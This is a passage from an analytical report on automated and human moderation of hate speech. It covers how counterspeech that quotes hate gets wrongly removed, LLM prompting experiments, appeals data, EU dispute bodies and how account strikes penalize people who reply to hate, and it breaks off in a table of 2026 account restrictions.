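Meta has used data from past appeals on a large scale. In *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022*, Rosen (2022), Meta's vice president of integrity, reported that Facebook acted on 10.6 million pieces of hate speech, down from 13.5 million the previous quarter. Rosen credited more accurate software, which had used the appeals data to identify posts that Meta might have removed by mistake. Rosen's examples were joking terms of endearment between friends and words that are offensive only in some settings. Rebuttals pose a similar problem of context, but the report did not mention them.

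A fall in removals can mean fewer mistakes or more missed hate. Over the same quarter, the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. The figures imply that the number of pieces Meta acted on only after a user report rose from about 0.6 million to about 1 million. Perhaps the more lenient software missed some hate that users then reported. Rosen wrote that the prevalence of harmful content stayed relatively consistent, which counts against a large increase in missed hate, though a small increase could be hard to see in such a broad measure.

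Data from appeals is also skewed. Many people whose posts a platform removes never appeal, and reviewers sometimes reject valid appeals. Two reviewers in turn judged the wampum belt post to be hate speech, so a detector trained on their decisions would have become more likely to flag similar posts. Reversals are the safest decisions to train on, especially those by specialists who saw the whole post.

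Reversed removals teach a detector only to be more lenient, because each is a post that should have stayed up. A builder also needs a comparable number of hateful posts that moderation missed, such as those that reviewers first left up and then removed when the person who reported them asked for another review. Without these, the detector could cut wrongful removals by flagging fewer posts of every kind, including hate.

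### Asking about use and mention first

With a language model, a builder can also change the instructions. Gligorić and colleagues started from a plain prompt that gave GPT-4 a one-sentence definition of hateful content and asked it to label each text. They then made three additions:

- An explanation of use and mention, which told the model that quoting or paraphrasing hate to provide a counternarrative is not hateful.
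- Five solved examples. Three were plainly hateful statements and two were rebuttals, one of which repeated a hateful claim about gay people word for word.
- An instruction to think step by step, so that the model first decided whether the text used or mentioned hateful language and only then gave its verdict.

The table shows how GPT-4 did with different parts of the prompt.

| Prompt | Rebuttals wrongly labelled hate | Hateful statements caught |
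|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| Definition and solved examples | 5.02% | 79.81% |
| Definition and explanation | 5.41% | 79.81% |
| All three additions | 1.55% | 77.61% |

The examples and the explanation each removed around 40% of the errors on rebuttals, with almost no increase in missed hate. The full prompt removed 83% of the errors and missed slightly more hate. The percentages are consistent with a drop from about 23 errors to 4 among some 260 answers. With so few errors, the full prompt's true error rate could easily be 3% or 4%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

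The prompt had a similar effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. It reduced errors on rebuttals of hate by 78%, while the amount of hate the model caught fell by only 4%. On misinformation, the same approach reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on rebuttals by 73%, but the amount of misinformation it caught fell by 27%. GPT-4 did not have this problem. A prompt that works well for one model and one kind of content can therefore make detection much worse with another.

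The test also seems to have left out the hardest posts, which quote hate to endorse it, like the one that praises a grandfather for calling Jews greedy. The prompt's explanation protects mentions only when they debunk something, but none of its five examples is a quotation that the poster agrees with or a rebuttal that attacks another group. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people could phrase harmful posts as counterspeech to benefit from the prompt. A builder who adapts the prompt should add both kinds of example and have the model decide whose words are hateful, what the poster thinks of them, and whom the poster's own words attack.

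### How the mix of posts changes the result

Whether the full prompt is worth using depends on how many rebuttals the detector processes. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 hateful posts and 5,000 rebuttals through GPT-4, and the error rates above hold. With the plain prompt, the model flags 800 hateful posts and about 445 rebuttals, so 36% of its flags are rebuttals. With the full prompt, it flags 776 hateful posts and about 78 rebuttals, so the share falls to 9%. The full prompt wrongly flags about 367 fewer rebuttals but misses 24 more hateful posts.

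The next table keeps the 1,000 hateful posts and reduces the number of rebuttals.

| Rebuttals | Rebuttals as a share of flags, before | After | Rebuttals saved | Extra hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36% | 9% | 367 | 24 |
| 500 | 5% | 1% | 37 | 24 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.2% | 7 | 24 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. With 5,000 rebuttals per 1,000 hateful posts, the platform saves about 15 rebuttals for each extra hateful post it misses, but with 100, it misses more than three extra hateful posts for each rebuttal it saves. At about 326 rebuttals, it saves as many rebuttals as it misses extra hateful posts. If the platform thinks missing a hateful post is three times as harmful as removing a rebuttal, it needs about 980 rebuttals before the full prompt does more good than harm.

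A platform could therefore use the full prompt only where rebuttals are common, for example on replies to posts it has already judged hateful. This calculation leaves out ordinary posts, which far outnumber both hateful posts and rebuttals. If the full prompt even slightly changed how often the model flagged ordinary posts, that could matter more than anything in the table.

### Giving the model the platform's written rule

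A platform with a written policy can put the policy, including its exceptions, into the model's instructions. Researchers have tested how well models follow such rules, and in particular whether models can judge what an author is doing when a rule requires looking beyond the wording.

Patel and colleagues gave models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. Adding the definition's list of examples helped most models but made two worse. A prompt that led the models through five steps worked better. It had them break the post down; look for sarcasm, criticism, quotation or news reporting; decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it; compare the post with the definition; and judge the author's stance towards Jews. When the researchers took each model's majority answer over 30 attempts, this prompt scored 0.03 to 0.13 higher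 than simply telling the models to think step by step, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then removed one step at a time. Performance fell without any of the steps on tone, awareness-raising or stance, but for most models it seemed to improve without the step that compared the post with the definition. Questions about a post's purpose helped more than an instruction to check it against the definition.

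Of 260 posts that all eight models still got wrong, a quarter were quotations or news-style reports, and that category contained most of the antisemitism that the models missed. Quotation can hide hostility as well as make an innocent post look hostile. Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagree about where the definition's line falls between antisemitism and criticism of Israel.

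When Zhang and colleagues switched models from a rule about offensive wording to one about hostile intent, GPT-5.2 went from flagging too much to missing two-thirds of the violations in one set of public comments. On a dataset published by OpenAI, though, it caught 90% of the violations of the intent rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 80%. Platforms can't assume that a model will perform the same on their posts as on someone else's.

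The researchers also compared each model's answers to the same post under the two rules. On the public comments, GPT-5.2 got both answers right 74% of the time when the rules called for different answers, but only 46% of the time when they called for the same answer. This is surprising, since changing the rule shouldn't matter when the correct answer stays the same. The likely explanation is that the model tended to flag posts under the wording rule and pass them under the intent rule, whatever they contained. That habit gives the right answers for a post full of swearing with no hostile purpose, but a wrong one under the wording rule for a mild post that neither rule forbids. If false alarms fall after a builder adds a purpose exception, the builder should check whether the model has become better at telling hateful posts from others or is just flagging fewer posts.

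*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) shows that telling a detector to allow reclaimed slurs can also make it more likely to pass real abuse. The study ran 300 posts through four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective. One of the moderation systems, Google's ShieldGemma, takes a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. Adding a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered this probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study, mainly because it had been flagging too much before the change.

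Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slur use improved the results of GPT-4o and some other models but worsened those of Llama 3 and another model. It also made "reclamatory" one of the most typical words in the models' explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The models repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever label they chose, so an explanation that cites reclaimed use is poor evidence that the model applied the definition properly.

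Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority view of annotators from the targeted communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement surely reflects the difficulty of the task, since annotators from those communities also disagreed with one another about such posts. The models were also old by the time the audit appeared in November 2026. But two of the systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, had fixed policies that the researchers couldn't adjust through the prompt, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so the audit was not a fair test of its intended job. The result is still a good reason for a platform to choose software whose policy it can edit.

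### What current models do with quotations and omissions

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese companies on HateCheck in September 2026. All four averaged more than 95% accuracy across the hateful and harmless cases, far better than the detectors of 2020. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 rebuttals that quote hate. In its explanations, the model acknowledged the quotation but condemned the words anyway. A prompt that only asks whether the text is a quotation would not fix this, because the model already recognizes quotations. The prompt also needs to state how a quotation should affect the label.

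Written rules can also cause errors. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the model Hy4 Preview missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants as a protected group. Hy4 still missed more attacks on women than identically worded attacks on other groups, even though the definition lists sex. It tended to label "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

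Human reviewers can use some common sense about what a policy's list leaves out, but a model may apply the list literally in one place and ignore it in another. After any change to the rule, the builder should therefore retest every protected group, including those the change wasn't about.

The Oversight Board's decisions seem like a natural test of whether a model can apply a rule with its exceptions, because the Board gives reasons for its answers, but predicting them correctly may not mean much. In one early trial, researchers gave language models a definition of hate speech that takes systemic discrimination into account and had them predict the Board's decisions. The researchers considered the first results promising, although the models still failed on a few cases. The original posts were not available, so the researchers used the Board's descriptions, which tend to highlight the details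 the Board thought important. A platform's model would have to find those details itself. For the case about violence against women, the researchers used a transcript that a chatbot had invented from the description. Their definition also differs from Meta's rule, which protects men and women equally, so a model could reach the Board's result by applying a different policy.

### When the text does not show the author's purpose

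All of these remedies require inferring what an author is doing from a post and its context. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) argues that posts often don't reveal this, even with context. Platform policies depend on the author's state of mind, but people rarely state their intentions in a short text, and the software has little else to analyze.

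Their review of earlier research suggests that few builders have tried to supply more. Of 42 datasets of abusive posts, 20 had annotator instructions that mentioned intent and 15 gave annotators any context. Only three did both and also asked who the target was. Of 168 papers on detection methods, only two described software that took account of a platform's rules. The review covers work up to early 2024, and the tests of written rules described above suggest that this last gap is closing.

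Wang, Koneru and colleagues point to problems with using context, including privacy, tired annotators and the difficulty of working at scale. Annotators may also agree less when they have more to interpret. An account's history would often show whether its owner is a racist or an anti-racist campaigner, but a platform would have to examine everything a person has posted to judge one reply. It would also treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them, and give newcomers no benefit of the doubt.

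A platform can save money by having a cheap detector read every post by itself and fetching the thread only for posts that score highly. This would prevent some wrongful removals, because a rebuttal that quotes hate usually scores high enough to get a second look. But it would still miss hateful replies that seem harmless until the reader sees the parent post. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, these were more common than replies that seemed hateful until the reader saw the parent.

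Platforms could also sometimes ask users why they are posting or sharing something, as Wang, Koneru and colleagues propose. A counterspeaker could quickly answer that she is quoting a post to condemn it, and the detector could take this into account. Hateful users could give the same answer, so it should carry no more weight than a disclaimer in a caption. Asking would help most with ambiguous posts, such as a screenshot of someone else's abuse with no caption.

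Even strong models make many errors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assessed open-source detectors, Perspective and GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. In every language, fully automatic moderation would have removed a large amount of permitted speech or missed a substantial share of the hate. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of detector scores were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Detectors also wrongly flagged some tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. But hateful tweets clustered near the top of the ranking, so a detector that is too unreliable to remove posts can still be good at choosing which ones people should review.

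Builders often send human reviewers the cases the software is unsure about. This works only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Wang and Song had four models rate their own confidence, and for two of them the ratings were a good guide to which answers were right. MiniMax, the model that had trouble with quotations, gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 84% of its mistakes. If a platform sent reviewers only the cases MiniMax was unsure about, they would never see most of those errors.

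## Human review and appeals

Automated detectors do less damage when a person checks their decisions, but human reviewers often make the same mistakes. On appeal, reviewers upheld the removals of the wampum belt, the Argentine poem and the Kenyan comment. A second review helps mainly when the second reviewer has information the first one lacked, such as the rest of the thread, an explanation from the author or more local knowledge.

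Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly removes one rebuttal in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly remove the same rebuttal only one time in 25. If both made mistakes because neither could see the post being rebutted, the rate would stay close to one in five.

### What a reviewer has to go on

Reviewers at Meta answer a series of guiding questions to decide whether a post broke the rules. In a 2021 case about a different policy, Facebook told the Oversight Board that the relevant guidance was in additional resources with details and examples, not in those questions. If the guidance on condemning hate is also in supplementary material, a reviewer in a hurry could answer every question without opening it.

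Asking reviewers to record which exception applies would at least remind them to look for one. Meta typically doesn't ask them to do this, according to *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, the company's response to the wampum belt case. Recording the exception would take longer, so reviewers would get through fewer posts, and they would need extra training to do it consistently.

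The same shortage of time affects the review of satire. After the Two Buttons decision, Meta developed a framework for recognising satire with advice from academics, journalists and comedians, but at first gave it only to regional teams and specialists. The company worried that if ordinary moderators escalated more posts, they would work more slowly and take specialists' time away from the most dangerous cases. A sarcastic rebuttal would therefore reach someone trained to assess it only if an ordinary moderator already suspected sarcasm.

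Reviewers also don't always see the whole post. At the end of 2025, Meta was still in the early stages of assessing whether it could show them every image in a carousel, as the Oversight Board had asked after the Argentine case.

Authors sometimes know even less than the reviewer about why a post was removed. In 2021, Meta's moderators could select only one violation for each post, even if they thought it broke several rules. The Oversight Board found that Facebook changed its reason for removing the Two Buttons meme without telling the author, whose notice still cited cruelty to victims. Someone who appeals such a notice by explaining that she wasn't mocking victims doesn't address the actual reason for the removal.

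### Language and location

In its reports to the EU, Meta describes all its moderators there as proficient in English, and 4% as working only in English, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). A platform could therefore give them all the same English guidance, but applying its distinctions to a post in another language is harder than understanding them.

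Reviewers can misread rebuttals because languages mark reported speech differently. A German writer can signal that a claim is someone else's by changing the verb. "Juden seien gierig" reports the accusation that Jews are greedy, while "Juden sind gierig" states it as fact. English guidance to look for quotation marks or phrases such as "he said" would not cover this, and a reviewer working quickly from a machine translation might never see it. There is little public evidence on how many mistakes this causes.

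Knowing a post's language is sometimes not enough to judge it. The wampum belt post was in English, and its two reviewers were in the Asia-Pacific region. When the Oversight Board asked whether reviewers are less accurate on possible hate speech from outside their region, Meta could not say. The same problem could arise in any language spoken on several continents. Some of Meta's Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking moderators in Europe review posts from elsewhere, so a moderator who knows the insults used in Madrid may have to judge those used in Buenos Aires.

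For other languages, the difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Meta's High Impact False Positive Override system sends posts that may have been wrongly removed for another review, even if nobody has appealed. In mid-2022 it had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers, who also had other work, according to the Oversight Board. One wrongly removed post entered the queue, but nobody reviewed it again, partly because of this shortage.

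A shortage of reviewers who know a language also leaves hate speech online. The Slovak association digiQ reported posts attacking Roma, Muslims, Jews, migrants and LGBTQI+ people, then took its complaints to an independent dispute body. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and platforms' automatic filters had missed them or the platforms had not assessed them. In 84% of the cases where the dispute body saw the post, it found that the post broke the platform's rules.

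### Letting authors explain themselves

Authors know whom they were quoting and why, so their comments could improve appeals. In June 2018, Meta let people request a second appeal and add comments in a text box. Reviewers knew that someone had already judged the post. Only 2% of the information people supplied supported reversing the removal. Many wrote that they disagreed with the rules or had not broken them, and others sent fragments or expressions of anger. Even relevant information was sometimes impossible to check.

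The 2% figure measures how useful the comments were, so it does not mean that 98% of the removals were correct. Someone whose rebuttal Meta had wrongly removed might well write "This is ridiculous", which gives a reviewer nothing to act on. The people in the trial were also making a second appeal, and most of them were probably not counterspeakers.

In December 2020 Meta tried a menu of reasons for appealing, with a text box for further explanation. One option was "I think Facebook misunderstood the context or intent of my post". Meta concluded that extra context could affect the outcome of an appeal, but it published no figures and kept looking for a better format. One idea was a separate menu for each type of violation.

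A menu of reasons for appeal is quick to use, works in any language and lets the platform sort appeals automatically. But a choice such as "I was condemning this" gives a reviewer nothing to verify. People can use a text box to give the fact a reviewer needs, such as the name of the person they quoted, but most don't. A better design would follow the menu with a narrow question. Someone who says she was repeating another person's words could be asked to highlight them and link to the post or article they came from. The reviewer could then check the source and see which words are the author's own, though not what she thinks of the words she quoted.

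Meta warned in 2021 that extra context might slow down reviewers and reduce the number of appeals they could handle. Language models could help by picking out the few useful comments. The Oversight Board (2024) has argued that people should be able to explain to whoever reviews their appeal, "whether human or AI", that a post was meant as satire, awareness raising or condemnation. A model would have to treat the explanation only as evidence, because an appellant could use it to instruct the model to restore the post.

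### What the February 2024 figures mean

Meta began letting users add context to their appeals on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024) is the main source of data on this option. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of the people appealing used the option. Of those, one in five said their post was meant "to raise awareness", and one in three chose "it was a joke".

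That works out at about 1.1 million claims of awareness raising and 1.9 million claims of joking in a single month. These totals may be too high for hate speech alone, because Meta doesn't limit its figure of more than 7.3 million appeals that month to hate speech and describes the feature as available for any policy.

The reasons users give in appeals come from people who want their posts back, so they can't show how often Meta was wrong. Someone who believes that Jews control the banks may sincerely think he is raising awareness. Most jokes don't qualify for an exception, because Facebook dropped its general humour exception after a civil rights audit in 2020 and kept a narrower one for satire.

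Estimating errors from these claims requires knowing how many of the appeals succeeded, but the Board's announcement gives no success rate. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says the feature has limited the wrongful removal of satire and other permitted posts, but it gives no outcomes either. If just one in 20 of the people who claimed to be raising awareness was right, Meta wrongly removed about 56,000 such posts that month.

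No public figure shows how often platforms reverse their decisions when people appeal by saying they were condemning hate. The closest figure covers all policies on many platforms. Over two years, users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission data in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). The rate for people who say they were condemning hate could be much higher or lower, and it would partly depend on who chooses to appeal.

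The Oversight Board also recommended that Meta prioritize human review of appeals that claim an exception. Meta used to rank appeals by how recent the removal was, how large the post's audience was and how confident it was in the first decision. In late 2022 it introduced a system that ranks them by how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be, according to Meta (2023). At the end of 2025, more than four years after the recommendation, the company was still assessing whether a claimed exception should count toward an appeal's priority.

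If ticking "to raise awareness" moved an appeal to the front of the queue, nearly everyone would tick it. A platform could instead prioritize an appeal only when independent evidence suggests the removed post was a rebuttal, for example if it shares a long run of words with the post it replied to. Hateful users would find that harder to fake after a removal.

### Outside routes in the European Union

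The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each removal in a statement of reasons (Article 17). Users can complain to the platform, which can't leave the decision to software alone (Article 20), and can take the dispute to a certified independent body (Article 21). People who report a post as hate speech can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

The explanations are often too vague to help. The law requires them to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out. Most statements that platforms submit to the EU's public database just cite a violation of their terms. A counterspeaker who learns only that she broke the hate speech rules can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked her condemnation or thought it too weak. A useful notice would identify the offending words and indicate whether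 the reviewer considered an exception.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies, is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It judges whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, including their exceptions. It announced that 77 of its first 141 decisions about Facebook (55%) went against the platform. Those decisions covered several policies and included both removals and posts that Facebook had left up, so the percentage isn't a rate of wrongful removal.

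More recent figures separate the two. The table shows the hate speech disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 in which Appeals Centre Europe could examine the post, as published in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decision the user challenged | Disputes reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, all platforms | 77 | 35 (45%) |
| Post left up, TikTok | 291 | 242 (83%) |
| Post left up, Instagram | 565 | 418 (74%) |
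| Post left up, Facebook | 385 | 235 (61%) |
| Post left up, YouTube | 192 | 111 (58%) |

Overall, the centre disagreed with 70% of the decisions to leave up reported hate speech. People choose which cases to bring, so this doesn't show that platforms miss 70% of hate. Three campaign groups, including digiQ, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about posts left up, and such groups pick cases they expect to win. The figure for removals comes from only 77 disputes, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way, and the centre doesn't report how many of the 77 posts were rebuttals. Still, its reviewers found many clear cases of missed hate that an appeals system designed only for authors would not have found.

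Decisions through this route took 65 days on average, by which time most threads have ended. They are also not binding. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In 72% of all its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content, so nobody had independently judged the post. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. YouTube also maintains that the Act doesn't apply to comments, which would exclude many counterspeech replies.

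The Oversight Board takes appeals from Meta's users inside and outside the EU, but in 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600. Its decisions affect most counterspeakers only through the changes Meta makes in response.

### What each remedy costs

Warning the author before removing a post is the cheapest remedy for the platform. In 2023 Meta began warning people whose posts were very likely to break its rules, so that they could delete the posts and try again. In one 12-week period it sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content. A counterspeaker who received a warning could add a sentence of condemnation and avoid both a removal and an appeal.

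But she could also delete the reply and not try again. The platform would have silenced a rebuttal without removing anything, so the loss would not appear in its removal or appeal figures. Hateful users, meanwhile, learn which words to change. Warnings make most sense for milder insults and posts that seem to quote someone. A threat shouldn't stay up while its author reconsiders. The warning should also ask whether the author is repeating someone else's words, since otherwise it only encourages people to leave the quotation out.

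A second option is to tell reviewers that the author has appealed the removal. At the time of the wampum belt case, Meta didn't, because it thought that doing so would bias the review. The Oversight Board thought it might lead to more careful decisions and asked Meta to test it. Meta replied that it had already researched the question and described the 2018 trial. But that trial also introduced the text box, so it can't show what effect telling reviewers had on its own.

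Both could be right, because a reviewer who expects mistakes will find more of them but also restore more hate. Suppose that telling reviewers about the dispute raises the share of wrongly removed rebuttals they restore from 60% to 75%, and the share of hateful posts they restore by mistake from 5% to 10%. If 300 of every 1,000 appeals concern rebuttals and the rest concern hateful posts, reviewers restore 45 more rebuttals and 35 more hateful posts. If only 100 concern rebuttals, they restore 15 more rebuttals and 45 more hateful posts. A platform should therefore try this first on appeals where wrongful removals are common, and test reviewers on posts whose correct labels it already knows.

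Review by people who know the language and the region addresses the cause of the errors more directly, but it takes the most resources. Local reviewers are scarce, and they can't judge new reports of hate while they handle appeals. A platform can limit the demand on them by sending them only the cases that depend on context, such as removed replies that repeat the post above, or posts in a dialect where a listed slur has other meanings. Specialists in satire could take the cases that local reviewers still find unclear.

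Meta has shown that choosing better which cases to review can help. In tests across ten languages, including Urdu, Burmese and Arabic, it used a single ranking to divide reviewers among its systems for catching mistakes. The number of removals reversed through one of these systems, High Impact False Positive Override, rose several-fold at launch, and Meta extended the ranking worldwide. Meta didn't publish the starting number, and the increase may be partly due to the system having more reviewers. Unlike appeals, High Impact False Positive Override can restore the posts of people who never complain.

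That system examines only posts that Meta has removed, so it doesn't catch hate that reviewers wrongly left up. Correcting those errors depends on someone reporting the post and then disputing the decision. This matters more since Meta began what it calls a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports". A platform that pays for better review of removals should spend some of that money on reviewing contested reports, especially in languages its detectors handle badly.

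## What wrongful removals cost the people who reply, and how to limit the penalty

A successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm of a wrongful removal. By the time the platform restores the reply, readers have usually left the thread, and the strike that came with the removal may already have restricted the author's account.

### From one removal to a suspended account

Suppose a woman on Facebook answers "Jews are born greedy" with the rebuttal about medieval stereotypes, and Meta removes her reply as hate speech. Other people's replies to hers disappear with it. If nobody has reported the original post, it stays up without her answer.

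She also gets a strike. On the scale Meta published in February 2023, a first strike brings only a warning. With two to six strikes, a user can temporarily lose particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops her from posting or commenting anywhere for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week and the tenth for 30 days. Strikes expire after a year. Meta's recommendation guidelines also exclude accounts that have recently broken its rules, so strangers may stop seeing her posts well before she is blocked from posting.

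Meta can skip most of this scale when it considers a violation severe. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that had posted only a profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's name contained a racial slur. After two users reported the account, Meta removed the picture, applied a "severe strike", limited the account's features, and permanently disabled it.

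A milder penalty would probably have achieved little in that case. But an anti-fascist group might use a similar photograph, or reclaim a slur by using it in its account name. Meta told the Board that it may disable an account over a slur in its name if the broader context shows an intent to break the rules. Reviewers get the same judgement about purpose wrong with single posts, and when they get it wrong here, the user loses everything she has posted.

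The strike scale is hardest on people who reply often. Suppose a volunteer posts 250 rebuttals in a year and the platform wrongly removes 2% of them, giving her five strikes on average. If the mistakes are independent, she has about a 24% chance of reaching seven strikes and losing the ability to post. If appeals reverse 60% of those removals and the platform erases the strikes, her average falls to two and her chance of reaching seven to less than 1%. At the same error rate, someone who posts one rebuttal a month would almost never reach seven strikes.

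### When the account belongs to a network

Some of the most frequent counterspeakers work together in groups such as #iamhere, which the Swedish journalist Mina Dennert founded on Facebook in May 2016. By 2021 its branches had more than 150,000 members in Europe, North America, India and Australia. Moderators post links to news articles whose comment sections have filled with hate or misinformation. Members then comment under the articles, add the hashtag so that others can find their comments, and support one another's comments. The branches run an estimated 10,000 of these "actions" a year, mainly for people who read the comments without joining in.

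Members of #iamhere need Facebook both to organise and to reply. From the second strike, Meta can restrict a volunteer from posting in groups, which would cut her off from her own group even if she could still comment elsewhere. If a moderator lost her account, the group might have nobody to run it. An action also brings many people to the same article within hours, all using the same hashtag, so spam filters could flag them even if no comment broke a rule. These risks are inferred from how #iamhere works, while the harm its members are known to have suffered is abuse, including threats and the publication of their private details.

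### Who replies and what stops them

Fear of such abuse is common among people who see hate and say nothing. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten activists who had answered hate for two to ten years, and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users. Of those surveyed, 70% had responded to hate speech at some point, counting dislikes and reports as responses. Although 22% saw hate speech frequently, only 8% frequently responded to it.

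The survey asked people who had seen hate why they had sometimes not responded, and let them choose several reasons. The most common reason was that a response would have no impact (73%), followed by fear of making people angry or receiving hateful or threatening messages (31%). Respondents also said they did not know what to say (22%), had no time (21%) or did not know how to phrase a response (17%).

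The survey did not list removal by the platform as an answer, so its results can't show how removal ranks against abuse. Anyone who worried about removal would have had to choose "other", as 9% did. People could raise the subject more freely in the interviews, but the barriers that Mun and colleagues identified from both groups were limited resources, lack of training, unclear impact and personal harm. *Behind the Counter* (2025), a survey of 458 Americans by Ping and colleagues, found that women, younger people and people who regularly saw hate were more reluctant to reply because they feared exposure, retaliation and harassment.

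On this evidence, moderation deters far fewer people than abuse does, but both samples could understate moderation's effect. Participants in the 2024 survey were 98% American and 83% white, so few belonged to the groups whose posts detectors misjudge most often. The ten activists were all still active, so the sample excluded people who had given up after a suspension. Removals may also strengthen people's doubt that replying has any effect, which is already the most common barrier.

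The ranking also matters for platforms that want to protect counterspeakers, because loosening a detector to reduce wrongful removals may leave up more of the abusive messages that keep people from replying.

### People who describe racism they have met

People have complained for years that platforms remove posts about racism. In July 2017, a white man in a grocery store near Boston directed a racist epithet at the two young sons of Francie Latour, a Black woman. Latour described the incident on Facebook, quoting the man. Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes, The Washington Post reported.

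In April 2019 USA Today reported that Black users called such removals "getting Zucked", after Mark Zuckerberg. One of these users was Carolyn Wysinger, a Californian teacher who had called white men "so fragile" after an actor admitted that he had once gone out hoping to kill a Black man. Facebook deleted her post and warned that she would be banned for 72 hours if she posted it again. Other activists kept spare accounts to use during suspensions, and friends spread the word when Facebook suspended an activist.

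An exception for quoted words should have covered Latour's post, which quoted an attack on her own children, but it would not have helped Wysinger, whose generalisation about white men was her own. A few newspaper interviews can't show how common either kind of removal was.

In later research, researchers ran real posts from a neighbourhood-based platform through five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such posts suppressed took a more negative view of the community and their place in it. The researchers also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made users less inclined to silence these posts, which is much cheaper than retraining a detector. The posts were testimony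 and not necessarily counterspeech, but they repeat hateful words for similar reasons.

### What others lose when a rebuttal disappears

The loss to other people depends partly on whether counterspeech works, and the best-known test found a small effect. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive either no reply or a reply that appealed to empathy, used humour or warned of consequences.

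The empathetic replies increased the deletion of old xenophobic tweets by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new ones over the next four weeks by 0.1. A standard deviation measures how much users ordinarily differ from one another. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. Removing one rebuttal therefore probably makes little difference to the person it answered, though removing thousands might matter.

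The effect of a rebuke also seems to depend on who delivers it. In an earlier Twitter experiment, a researcher used accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had harassed others with an anti-Black slur. The men used the slur significantly less after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. If a large following makes a rebuke more effective, a suspension that forces a counterspeaker to start again with no followers deletes their posts and also makes their later rebukes less effective.

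Counterspeakers often write for the people reading along, but the evidence about these readers is more limited. A study of the German branch of #iamhere followed the group's actions on 167 news articles over three months in 2017 and 2018, and concluded that they made the discussions more rational, constructive and polite on average. But members choose which threads to enter, so it is hard to tell how much of the change they caused.

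A platform might hope to replace lost rebuttals with automatic ones. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a language model answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. In some versions the model saw only the comment, while in others it also saw the conversation or the commenter's earlier posts, or had extra training on example replies. Almost 4,800 people then rated replies from seven versions.

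Two of the six tailored versions beat the generic replies on some ratings. One was given the earlier conversation, and the other was also given the author's past comments. The four versions with extra training did worse on nearly everything except sounding human. In one of those four, 91% of the replies didn't try to correct the author or appeal to any norm. Raters also found angry replies less persuasive.

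The raters were guessing whether a reply would persuade someone else, and they often disagreed. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting rather than attacks on a protected group. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment that measured behaviour directly. In it, tailored replies from a language model increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Hangartner and colleagues found no consistent effect from warnings, so the results may depend on wording and setting. Being able to generate replies automatically is a poor reason for platforms to care less about removing human ones.

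### The account restrictions of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, Meta wrongly restricted several prominent accounts. None of the cases below is known to have involved counterspeech, and the reasons given were mostly unrelated to hate speech.

| Account | What happened | Rule or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The Stud, a queer nightclub in San Francisco | Suspended in July, later restored | Human trafficking, according to its owners |
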